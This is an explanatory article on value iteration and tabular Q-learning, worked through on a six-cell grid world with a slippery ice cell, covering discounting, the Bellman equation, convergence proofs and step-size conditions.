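# Value iteration and tabular Q-learning in grid worlds: convergence, discounting and random transitions

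## Grid worlds, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, uses the rewards that follow its choices to improve them. It builds on the older mathematical theory of sequential decisions, in which each choice earns an immediate reward and affects which choices come next. Value iteration and Q-learning are the two classical methods for finding the best way to act in small problems of this kind. Value iteration computes the solution from a complete description of the problem's rules, while Q-learning works towards the same solution from experience, without that description.

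Textbooks often introduce both methods on a grid world, a board of cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right and collects rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a robot looks for a charging station. It receives a small penalty for every step, a penalty for hitting a wall, and a reward for reaching the charger. Chris Watkins, who invented Q-learning, cautions in his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* that a grid world is not a realistic model of navigation. A cell can stand for any situation the agent can recognise, and a move for any action that leads from one situation to another. Grids are popular because people can easily see the values and paths.

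### The six-cell grid

Six cells and a pit are enough to pose a real decision:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | T2 | T3 |
| S (start) | X (ice) | G (goal, +10) |
| | pit (−10) | |

The agent starts at S. Entering G pays +10 and entering the pit pays −10, and both end the episode (one run from start to finish). All other moves pay 0, and a move off the grid leaves the agent in place. Cell X is icy, so a move attempted from X ends in the pit with probability p, the slip probability, and otherwise succeeds. Moves from all other cells are deterministic.

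The agent has two sensible routes from S. It can move right twice, through X to G, and risk a fall. Or it can go up to T1, right through T2 to T3, and down to G, which takes four moves and carries no risk. The better route depends on how slippery the ice is and how much a two-move delay matters.

This grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (here the six cells and the pit), actions (up, down, left, right), transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Taking "right" in X leads to G with probability 1 − p and to the pit with probability p. Hasegawa-Johnson's lectures, *Markov Decision Processes*, use a better-known grid in which every move is random, going in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and veering to each side with probability 0.1. The grid here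 has only one slippery cell, so the calculations are short enough to do by hand.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent at T2 faces the same probabilities whether it came from T1 or from X. If the ice grew thinner with each crossing, the state would have to include the number of crossings so far as well as the agent's cell. Adding the relevant history to the state is the usual way to restore the Markov property. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) does this for a factory machine with several hidden sources of failure. The state lists, for each source, how many items the machine has produced since that source was last inspected.

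### From paths to policies

The solution of an ordinary maze is a path. Once moves can go wrong, a path may not be enough, as Hasegawa-Johnson points out, because a robot that veers off its path lands in a cell for which the path contains no instruction. What the robot needs is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. (In the six-cell grid a slip ends the episode, so a path from S would in fact do. The policy also covers an agent that starts somewhere else, or that wanders off while it is still learning.)

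A policy is also much smaller than a complete list of plans. To act well, an agent needs to know only the right decision for its current state at each moment. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) rejects the straightforward approach of listing every possible sequence of decisions, computing what each one earns and picking the best, because it demands too much information. Four actions over ten moves already give 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million. The six-cell grid has five cells in which the agent must choose, so it has 4⁵ = 1,024 policies, however long an episode lasts.

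In MDPs with discounting, a policy that depends only on the current state can be as good as one that also depends on the time or the past. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, take from earlier theory the result that at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it always prescribes the same action in the same state.

### Discounted return

To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Suppose that every step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent that crosses the ice safely receives its 10 on the second move, one step later than an immediate reward, so the 10 counts as 9. Along the top row the 10 arrives on the fourth move and counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The multiplier is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the total is the discounted return:

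r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. Since ordinary moves on the six-cell grid pay 0, discounting is the only thing that makes a long route worse than a short one.

Hasegawa-Johnson motivates the discount factor γ with a contest whose winner may take $60,000 now or $1,000 a year forever. With inflation at 3.8%, next year's $1,000 is worth about $962 today, so γ is 0.962. The endless payments are then worth 1,000/(1 − 0.962), or about $26,316, so the winner should take the $60,000. The same sum shows why 1/(1 − γ), here about 26 years, is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards count. This planning horizon is ten steps for γ = 0.9.

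With p = 0.1, an agent that crosses the ice gets a discounted return of 9 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Bellman observed in 1954 that it generally makes no sense to maximise the return when the outcome is random, and that some average must be used instead. The standard choice is the expected value, which is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2 for the route across the ice, although no single episode yields 7.2. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent to risk itself, and avoids the pit only to the extent that the −10 lowers the average.

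### The values V* and Q*

The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the value of S is 7.2 under the policy that crosses the ice and 7.29 under the policy that takes the top row. V* is the highest value a state has under any policy. No policy does better from S than the top row, so V*(S) = 7.29.

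Working back from the goal gives the values of the other cells. T3 is one move from G, so V*(T3) = 10. T2 is one move further away and is worth 9, and T1 is worth 8.1. From X the best move is right, which gives V*(X) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

V* shows how good it is to be in a cell but does not directly show what to do there. For that there is Q*(s, a), the best achievable expected discounted return from state s after the given first action a. The agent takes action a once, whether or not it is a good idea, and acts optimally from then on. For S and X the numbers are:

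| Cell | up | right | down | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7.29 | 7.20 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| X | 6.29 | 8.00 | −10.00 | 4.90 |

The two entries of 6.56 are for moves that bump into the edge. Each wastes one step, after which the agent can still take the best route, so its value is 0.9 × 7.29. Moving down from X takes the agent into the pit.

V*(s) is the largest entry in the row for s. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and it is optimal when the estimates equal Q*. Watkins and Dayan explain that Q* is useful in practice because an agent that has learned it can choose the best action without predicting what any action will lead to. They add that the Q* values are unique even where the optimal policy isn't. For example, on dry ice (p = 0), an agent at T2 can go right and then down, or down and then right, and either first move has the value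 9.

### The Bellman optimality equation

The numbers above came from working backwards and from knowing which moves were sensible. The general method needs an equation that the right values must satisfy, whatever the grid looks like. At S the agent can move to T1, move to X, or bump into the edge and stay. None of these moves pays anything at once, so

V*(S) = max { γV*(T1), γV*(X), γV*(S) }.

At X the four actions are right, up, left and down, in that order:

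V*(X) = max { 10(1 − p) − 10p, γ(1 − p)V*(T2) − 10p, γ(1 − p)V*(S) − 10p, −10 }.

The first three actions carry the same risk of a fall, and no state is worth more than 10, so moving right is never worse than the others. The equation for X therefore reduces to V*(X) = 10 − 20p.

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state to which it leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. This is the Bellman optimality equation:

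V*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) )

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the move, and a state that ends the episode has the value 0. The same equation for Q* is

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ).

The equation expresses Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If a best route from S starts by going up to T1, the rest of it must be a best route from T1. Choosing among long plans therefore reduces to choosing a single action in each state.

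In some problems, one can solve the equation by starting at the end. Hasegawa-Johnson's example is a quiz show in which a wrong answer loses everything. Before the last question, the contestant holds $11,100 and has a one in ten chance of raising it to $61,100. Playing on is worth $6,110 on average, so it is better to stop. One question earlier, the contestant holds $1,100 and has an even chance of reaching the position worth $11,100. Playing on is then worth $5,550, so it is better to continue. Each value depends only on later ones because the quiz never returns to an earlier question.

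On a grid the agent can return to earlier states, so their values can depend on each other. V*(S) depends on V*(T1), which depends on V*(S) because the agent may step back down. V*(S) also appears on both sides of its own equation, since bumping leaves the agent at S. The values are still well defined, though Watkins and Dayan concede that the definition might look circular. The bumping move shows why the circularity does not prevent this. If bumping were the best action at S, V*(S) would have to equal 0.9 × V*(S), which is possible only if V*(S) is 0, and the top row already guarantees more than that.

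Hasegawa-Johnson notes that there is one equation for each state and that the maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so they have no closed-form solution. For a fixed policy there is no maximum, so the equations are linear and can be solved by matrix inversion. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. According to Watkins's slides, a set of Q values that satisfies the equation for every state and action is optimal, and the greedy policy based on it earns the highest possible expected return. Value iteration uses the equation as an update rule, applying it to every state repeatedly.

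### Planning and learning

Everything so far assumed that p is known. Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can plan, which means calculating the best policy without moving on the grid. A learner has only samples. When it tries "right" in X, it sees either a reward of 10 and the cell G or a reward of −10 and the pit, but not how likely each was. With p = 0.1, there is a 35% chance that ten crossings in a row succeed, and a learner with that experience has no evidence that the ice is dangerous.

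Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a second condition for planning by exact calculation, which is that the states and actions must be few enough to list in a table. Murphy expects at least one of the two conditions to fail in typical applications.

A middle way is for the agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its samples and then plan as if the estimates were correct. Watkins and Dayan warn against relying on the model this way early on, when it is poor. Q-learning uses no model and updates its estimates of Q* directly from each move. Watkins and Dayan also describe the difference as a matter of degree, since a Q-learning agent that stores its experience and reuses it many times ends up close to planning with an estimated model.

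Historically, planning came first. The mathematician Richard Bellman began studying what he called multistage decision processes at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1949, and a year later he named the subject "dynamic programming". Dreyfus reprints Bellman's recollections in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman had intended the theory for problems involving chance, and he was struck to find that the solution of such a problem was "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy". His paper on Markovian decision processes and his book *Dynamic Programming* both appeared in 1957.

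Three decades later, Watkins brought learning into this work by thinking about animals. He tells the story on Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page. He was working at Philips Research Laboratories, with an unfinished doctorate, when he read a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. He looked for a theory to explain why it worked and found one in the company library, in a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins asked what a small animal could do if it lived inside an MDP, did not know its structure and met it one state at a time. His Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), argues that animals are unlikely to carry out textbook dynamic programming, but that they could learn the values of actions directly, with no model of their surroundings and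 very little memory. The thesis only sketched a proof that this works. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out a gap in the proof, which he and Watkins closed in a joint paper in 1992.

### Why a table allows exact statements

Value iteration and Q-learning in their basic forms store their estimates in a table. For Q-learning on the six-cell grid, the table has 20 entries, one for each of the four actions in five cells. G and the pit need no entries because the episode ends there. The Bellman equation determines the correct value of each entry, so the error of an estimate is its difference from that value. In his slides, Watkins first computes the optimal values of a larger grid by dynamic programming, then shows what a Q-learning agent has learned after 500 trials, after 5,000, and so on up to 5 million.

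A table also keeps its entries separate, so correcting the estimate for "right" in X leaves the other 19 unchanged. When there are too many states to list, a program has to compute its estimates from a formula with fewer adjustable numbers than a table would have entries. Correcting one estimate then changes others, possibly moving them away from their correct values. This is one reason the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan assumes a table. They note that Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly without one.

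## Value iteration when the rules are known

Value iteration solves the Bellman optimality equation by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every state a starting value, for example 0. States that end the episode always keep the value 0.
2. For each state, work out what each action would earn if the current values of the next states were correct, and write the largest result into a new table. Doing this once for every state is a sweep.
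3. Replace the old table with the new one and repeat until the values barely change.
4. Return the greedy policy for the final table.

If Vₖ is the table after k sweeps, step 2 is

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′) )

This is the Bellman optimality equation with old values on the right and new values on the left.

### Four sweeps on the six-cell grid

This example uses γ = 0.9 and slightly worse ice than before, with p = 0.2. All values start at 0. In the first sweep, only the two cells next to G change. T3 rises to 10, and X rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. In the second sweep, T2 becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and S becomes 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. T1 stays at 0 because its neighbours S and T2 were still 0 in the old table. T1 reaches 8.1 in the third sweep, S reaches 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 in the fourth, and the fifth changes nothing.

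| After sweep | S | X | T1 | T2 | T3 | Largest error | Greedy choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | right (ice) |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | right (ice) |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 1.89 | up (detour) |
| 4 | 7.29 | 6 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | up (detour) |

When the table starts at 0, the value of a state after k sweeps is the best expected return of an agent that has only k moves left. An agent at S with three moves cannot finish the top row, so it can reach G only over the ice, and the value of S after three sweeps is 5.4. With a fourth move, the detour becomes possible.

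The greedy choice at S switches to the detour right after the third sweep, although the table still gives S the wrong value of 5.4. The greedy policy compares the discounted values of the neighbouring cells, 0.9 × 8.1 for T1 and 0.9 × 6 for X, and both cells' values are already correct.

### Why the errors shrink

The largest error in the table falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1, a factor of 0.9 each time, and then falls faster. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

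To prove it, take any two tables V and W, let d be the largest difference between them in any state, and apply one sweep to each. For a given state and action, the rewards are the same, so the two results differ only by γ times an average of the differences between V and W. That average is at most d, so the results differ by at most γd. The sweep then keeps the best action's result. If no number in a list changes by more than γd, the largest number doesn't either, so after the sweep the two tables differ by at most γd in every state. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.

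The contraction shows that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. If the first sweep from any starting table changes no value by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third none by more than γ²c, and so on. The changes to each value add up to at most c/(1 − γ), so each value converges to a limit. Another sweep leaves these limits unchanged, so they solve the equation. If the largest difference between two solutions were d, a sweep would leave both unchanged but also reduce that difference to at most γd, so d must be 0.

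This solution is V*. After n sweeps from 0, the table holds the best return over n moves. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, rewards after move n can change the return by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ). This bound goes to 0 as n grows, so the limit is the best return over an episode of any length. The same expression bounds the error after n sweeps.

Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, trace the convergence rate γ to Ronald Howard's 1960 work, along with the finding that no better rate holds in every problem. A single cell that gives a reward of 1 on every move, forever, shows why. At γ = 0.9 its value is 10, and after n sweeps starting from 0 the error is exactly 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

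The error is guaranteed to fall to a hundredth of its initial value or less after n sweeps if γⁿ ≤ 0.01. This takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Both are close to 4.6 times the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the agent looks.

### When to stop

Computing the error exactly requires knowing V*, but the change in the last sweep gives a bound on it. If no value changed by more than c, all later sweeps together can change a value by at most γc + γ²c + … = γc/(1 − γ). This bound is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a programmer who stops because no value changed by more than 0.01 may still have values that are wrong by almost 1.

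Wrong values matter only if they lead to wrong actions. Suppose that every value is within δ of the truth. Then the estimate for each action is within γδ of the truth. In the worst case the greedy policy overrates a bad action by γδ and underrates the best one by γδ, so its choice costs at most 2γδ. The agent may repeat a mistake of this size on every move, and with discounting the total loss comes to at most

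2γδ/(1 − γ)

The bound is 18δ at γ = 0.9 and 198δ at γ = 0.99, and it is often very loose. After two sweeps on the six-cell grid, the largest error is 8.1, so the bound is 145.8. The greedy policy at that point sends the agent over the ice and loses only 1.89.

A better stopping rule uses the span of the last change, which is the largest change in any state minus the smallest. The span ignores any change that all states share, since adding the same number to every value doesn't alter any greedy choice. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) uses this rule to find a policy whose value is within η of optimal in every state. The algorithm stops when the span is at most (1 − γ)η/γ and returns the actions picked in the last sweep.

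For η = 0.1 at γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.011. The spans on the six-cell grid (counting the end of the episode as a state that never changes) are 10, 9, 8.1, 1.89 and 0, so the algorithm stops after the fifth sweep. Feinberg and He also give a bound on the number of sweeps that can be calculated in advance. For a table that starts at 0, the bound is log((1 − γ)η/D) / log γ, rounded up, where D is the span of the best immediate rewards. Here D is 10, and the bound is 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. The bound rises steadily with γ, but the number of sweeps the algorithm needs may not. In one of their three-state examples, it needs 3 sweeps at γ = 0.24, 4 at γ = 0.47 and 3 at γ = 0.48.

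### Why the policy settles before the values

Value iteration can keep changing the values of a discounted problem forever, by smaller and smaller amounts. But there are only finitely many policies, and once the errors are small enough compared with the gaps between the best actions and the rest, the greedy policy is optimal and stays optimal as the values become more accurate.

On the six-cell grid, the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions is at S. Going up is worth 7.29 there, and the second-best action is bumping into the edge, not stepping onto the ice, at 6.56. The gap is 0.729, so the greedy policy is guaranteed to be optimal once 2γδ is below 0.729, which happens when the largest error δ is below 0.405. If each sweep only reduced the error to 0.9 times its previous value, this would take 31 sweeps, but the policy was already optimal after three.

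Operations researchers have studied this effect since the early decades of the field, in results called turnpike theorems. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves that when enough moves remain, the best immediate decision is also best if the process continues forever. The smallest sufficient number of moves is called the turnpike integer, and the paper gives an upper bound on it. On the six-cell grid with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the turnpike integer is 4. The theorem justifies a common shortcut, in which the agent plans a fixed number of moves ahead, makes the first one, and plans again. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) proves a similar theorem without discounting.

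Value iteration can reach an optimal policy and then leave it, as Feinberg and He (2025) point out in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*. For example, if action A gives a reward of 2 at once and 10 on the fourth move, and action B gives only 4, on the second move, then with γ = 0.9 A is worth 9.29 and B is worth 3.6. A has the higher value after the first sweep because of its immediate reward. B has the higher value after the second and third sweeps, and A does from the fourth sweep on. Stopping when the policy has not changed for a sweep or two may therefore be too early.

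Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, explains the early settling by splitting the error into a shift common to all entries and an uneven remainder. Lee's version of the algorithm keeps a table of action values, so it works towards Q* directly. If every entry is 5 too high, the greedy policy is already optimal, and at γ = 0.9 the next sweep leaves every entry 4.5 too high. A common shift like this shrinks by exactly the factor γ in each sweep and doesn't change the greedy policy. Only the uneven part can make the greedy policy suboptimal. Lee proves that once the uneven part is less than half the smallest gap in value between optimal and other actions, the greedy policy is optimal and stays optimal in all later sweeps. This happens after finitely many sweeps for any starting table.

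In the long run, the uneven part shrinks by at least a factor of γ per sweep, and sometimes much faster. Lee's example has three states, two actions and γ = 0.95, and every action can lead to every state. Near the solution, each sweep multiplies the uneven part by about 0.534, so a hundredfold reduction takes 8 sweeps, while the common shift needs 90. In Lee's plots, runs from 12 starting tables all approach the line of harmless shifts first and the correct values later. The single run shown in detail is weaker evidence because, as Lee acknowledges, its greedy policy was optimal from the start.

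A guaranteed rate better than γ requires some number of moves after which any two starting points have a chance of ending up in the same place, whichever policies the agent follows. In Lee's example a single random move is enough. A grid in which the agent can stand still fails the condition, because a policy that bumps into the edge at both S and T3 keeps those two starting points apart forever. The theorem therefore guarantees only the usual rate for the six-cell grid. The actual run does better because those policies play no part in it, and Lee notes that the condition can be stronger than a particular run requires. Once the greedy policy is optimal, only optimal policies matter. On the six-cell grid the optimal policy ends the episode within four moves from any cell, so the uneven part soon vanishes completely.

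### Worst cases and the cost of a sweep

Near-ties between actions make value iteration slow to find an optimal policy. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, build a three-state problem in which the agent chooses once, between a payment now and an income of 1 per move forever, starting on the next move. At γ = 0.9 the income is worth 9, but after j sweeps value iteration has counted only j instalments, worth 9 × (1 − 0.9ʲ). If the immediate payment is 8.99, the greedy choice is wrong until 65 sweeps have been completed. If the payment is 8.999999, it is wrong until 152 have been completed.

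Feinberg and Huang add more actions, each with a reward still closer to the tie, to make the number of sweeps grow arbitrarily fast relative to the number of actions. Value iteration is therefore not strongly polynomial, meaning that no polynomial in the number of states and actions bounds its running time for a fixed γ. An earlier bound by Paul Tseng is polynomial, but it also depends on the number of digits needed to write the rewards and probabilities, and rewards closer to the tie need more digits (8.999999 rather than 8.99).

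In these examples, an agent that wrongly takes 8.999999 instead of 9 loses only a millionth, so the 2020 result of Feinberg and He is more useful in practice. For a given γ, range of rewards and acceptable loss, their bound on the number of sweeps does not depend on the number of states or actions.

Near-ties also occur at discount factors close to those where the best policy changes. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that the turnpike integer is finite for every fixed γ but, except in some problems, grows without limit near certain values of γ. The six-cell grid is one of the exceptions. No best route in it revisits a cell, so four sweeps from 0 give exact values at any γ. In their 2025 paper, Feinberg and He show that the turnpike integer is at most the number of states when γ is small enough. They also suggest shifting γ slightly when value iteration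 is slow to find an optimal policy.

*Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2013) reports that value iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time on shortest-path problems if no loop has a negative total weight, but can take exponential time when transitions are random.

In one sweep, value iteration adds up a term for every possible next state of each state-action pair, so the number of operations is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of pairs. Policy iteration, the main alternative, computes the exact values of its current policy by solving a system of linear equations, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. For a fixed γ it is strongly polynomial, but solving the equations in each round takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. With 10,000 cells and four actions, that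 is about 10¹² operations, against at most 4 × 10⁸ for a sweep. On a grid, a sweep takes even fewer operations because a move can lead to only a few cells. In the six-cell grid, the 20 pairs have 23 possible outcomes in total.

The program can also finish in fewer sweeps if it overwrites each value as soon as it computes the new one, instead of building a new table, so that later updates in the same sweep use the new value. If it updates the six-cell grid in the order T3, T2, T1, X, S, the first sweep gives the final values, 10, 9, 8.1, 6 and 7.29. In the opposite order, S, X, T1, T2, T3, it still takes four sweeps. The convergence proof also covers these in-place updates. Each update leaves its cell with an error of at most γ times the largest error in the current table, so no update raises the largest error, and once the program has updated every cell, the largest error is at most γ times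 its earlier size. The values therefore converge whatever the order, even if the program updates some cells more often than others, provided that it never stops updating any of them.

### What fails without discounting

The proof fails when γ = 1 because a sweep may not reduce the largest error, though it still never increases it. Two things then go wrong on the six-cell grid.

The first is a tie between actions at S. Delay does not reduce the reward's value, so S, T1, T2 and T3 are all worth 10. At S, going up leads to a cell worth 10, and bumping into the edge leads back to S, also worth 10. Value iteration from 0 still finds the correct values in four sweeps, but the greedy policy may bump into the edge forever and earn nothing.

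The second problem is that, at γ = 1, the Bellman equation has wrong solutions. If the values of S, T1, T2 and T3 start at 20, they stay there, because each of these cells has an edge to bump into, and bumping gives 1 × 20 = 20, which is more than the reward of 10 at G. X settles at 14, since moving up from it appears to be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10. All these values satisfy the equation, although no agent can collect more than 10. At γ = 0.9, from the same starting values, each bump multiplies the 20 by 0.9. The false values shrink until the real rewards determine the result, and all values are correct after ten sweeps.

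Value iteration converges to the correct values without discounting if every policy ends the episode. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the episode ends within n moves with probability at least q. An error in the value of a later state matters only if the episode gets that far, so n sweeps multiply the largest error by at most 1 − q. A robot whose battery lasts for 20 moves meets this condition, provided that the state includes the battery level. The six-cell grid doesn't, because the agent can bump or walk in circles forever. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each move would also solve both problems there, since bumping would then lower the total reward. Convergence could still be slow. Starting from 20, the value of T3 would fall by only 0.1 per sweep and take 101 sweeps to reach its correct value of 9.9.

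Some tasks never end, and their undiscounted total reward then usually grows without limit. The usual remedy is to compare policies by their average reward per move. Suppose the agent on the six-cell grid goes straight back to S whenever an episode ends. With p = 0.2, the ice earns 6 on average in two moves, or 3 per move, while the top row earns 10 in four moves, or 2.5 per move. The top row is better in a single episode at γ = 0.9, by 7.29 to 5.4, but here the ice is better because a slower route also delays every later episode.

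In this restarting grid, plain value iteration at γ = 1 gives S the values 0, 6, 6, 12, 12, 18, 18 and so on. These values grow without limit, but their ratio to the number of sweeps approaches 3, the best average reward. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, start from the classical result that the error of this ratio after k sweeps is at most 2/k times a constant that depends on the starting values. They prove that this 1/k rate is the best possible for methods of this type.

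A good estimate of the average does not guarantee a good policy. After every even-numbered sweep on the restarting grid, S and X have the same value, so moving right from S ties with bumping into the edge. This happens because the best policy visits S exactly every second move. Classical theorems rule out such periodic policies by assumption.

One remedy is to move each value only halfway from the old number to the new one. On the restarting grid, one such sweep from 0 leaves S at 0 and X at 3. A full update would then add 3 to each, which is the correct average, and moving right is clearly better than bumping. Lee and Ryu prove that this relaxed value iteration works in general. After an initial phase, the loss in average reward falls at least in proportion to 1/√k. The rate improves to 1/k with anchored value iteration, which mixes a shrinking share of the starting values into each new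 table. They also prove that no method of this type can improve on anchored value iteration by more than a factor of 8 in problems where the agent can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other.

These are worst-case rates, and Mustafin and colleagues argue that they are too pessimistic. If the optimal policy is unique and always leads the agent into the same set of states, the span of the error shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor over each fixed number of sweeps. This also holds for the average reward, and with discounting the rate is better than γ. The policy must also not be periodic, or the oscillation on the restarting grid would never die out. Mustafin and colleagues ran value iteration on a nine-state example and a random ten-state problem, with γ between 0.8 and 0.999. In both, the span of the error fell geometrically, and the rate stayed clearly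 below 1 as γ approached 1.

Average-reward problems are hardest when they contain several regions that the agent cannot leave after entering. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) explains that an algorithm must then find both how to reach the best region and how to act inside it.

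## Q-learning and the conditions under which it converges

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities because each of its updates averages over every possible next state. Q-learning replaces that average with a single observed move. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′. The Bellman optimality equation for Q* averages the following quantity over all the states that might have come next:

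r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The agent has seen only one of those states, but the world drew it with the same probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that the average uses. For a given table, the quantity computed from the observed move (the sample) therefore has the right expected value. A single sample can still be far off, so Q-learning moves the old estimate only part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

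The step size α is the fraction of the gap that the update closes. All other entries keep their values.

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as a stochastic form of value iteration and explains why it stores Q-values instead of state values. The equation for V* takes the maximum over averages, so the agent would have to know the average result of every action before it could pick the best, but each move reveals only one outcome of one action. The equation for Q* takes the maximum over the next state's Q-values, which the agent can look up in its table.

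### Five crossings of the ice

With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 as before, the correct value of the entry for moving right from X is 6. The episode ends after this move, so each sample is just the reward. Suppose the agent crosses safely twice, falls once, and crosses safely twice more. The table shows the estimate when the nth update uses step size 1/n, and when every update uses 0.5. Both columns start from 0.

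| Crossing | Sample | Estimate with α = 1/n | Estimate with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | +10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −10 | 3.33 | −1.25 |
| 4 | +10 | 5 | 4.38 |
| 5 | +10 | 6 | 7.19 |

With α = 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of the samples. It is exactly right after five crossings only because one fall in five happens to match p = 0.2. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun, 2022) points out that the convergence of such an average is the strong law of large numbers. With α = 0.5, the latest sample always makes up half of the estimate, so one fall takes it from 7.5 to below 0.

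The entry for moving right from S is harder, because its samples depend on other entries. On the first crossing, the entries for X are all 0 when the agent steps onto the ice, so the sample is 0. On the next four crossings, the agent looks up 10, 10, 3.33 and 5 for X and gets the samples 9, 9, 3 and 4.5. With α = 1/n, the estimate for S is 0, 4.5, 6, 5.25 and then 5.1, while the correct value is 5.4. The law of large numbers doesn't prove convergence here, because the expected value of the samples changes as the table does. A proof has to show that all the entries converge together.

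### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry of the table converges to its Q* value with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- Step sizes are at least 0 and below 1. For each pair, the step sizes used in its updates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
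- γ is below 1. If γ is 1, the episode must be certain to end whatever the agent does.

Convergence with probability 1 still allows for runs in which Q-learning doesn't converge to the correct values. An agent could in principle cross the ice safely every time, forever, and never learn of the danger, but the probability of this is 0.

The step sizes 1/n meet the two conditions on sums, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the squares add up to about 1.64. The first step size is 1, which the 1992 theorem excludes but *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) allows. A step size of 1 overwrites the initial value with the first sample.

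The list is partly redundant. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) note in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the step-size condition already implies infinitely many updates, because finitely many step sizes of at most 1 cannot add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random world without infinite coverage, though they concede that it may seem a strong demand. The moves don't have to form a continuous walk, however, so a programmer with a simulator could place the agent in any cell, try any action, and then place it somewhere else.

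### A contraction plus noise that averages out

Jaakkola and colleagues and Tsitsiklis independently proved the theorem with tools from stochastic approximation, the theory of finding an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Their proofs start from the error of an entry, meaning its difference from Q*. An update turns the old error into

(1 − α) · old error + α · (expected sample − Q*) + α · noise

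where the noise is the difference between the actual and the expected sample. By the argument that made value iteration a contraction, the expected sample differs from Q* by at most γ times the largest error in the table. The noise has an expected value of 0, whatever has happened so far.

Tsitsiklis's proof then works in rounds. Suppose that from some point on no error exceeds D. Without noise, repeated updates would bring every error down to γD or arbitrarily close to it, because the step sizes add up to infinity and so the weight of the old error shrinks to 0. The noise enters each entry as a weighted average of many random disturbances, and the condition on the squares of the step sizes makes this average go to 0. At γ = 0.9, then, no error exceeds, say, 0.95D from some later point on. Repeating the argument gives a bound of 0.95 × 0.95D, and so on towards 0. Every round requires further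 updates of every entry, so the agent can never stop trying any action.

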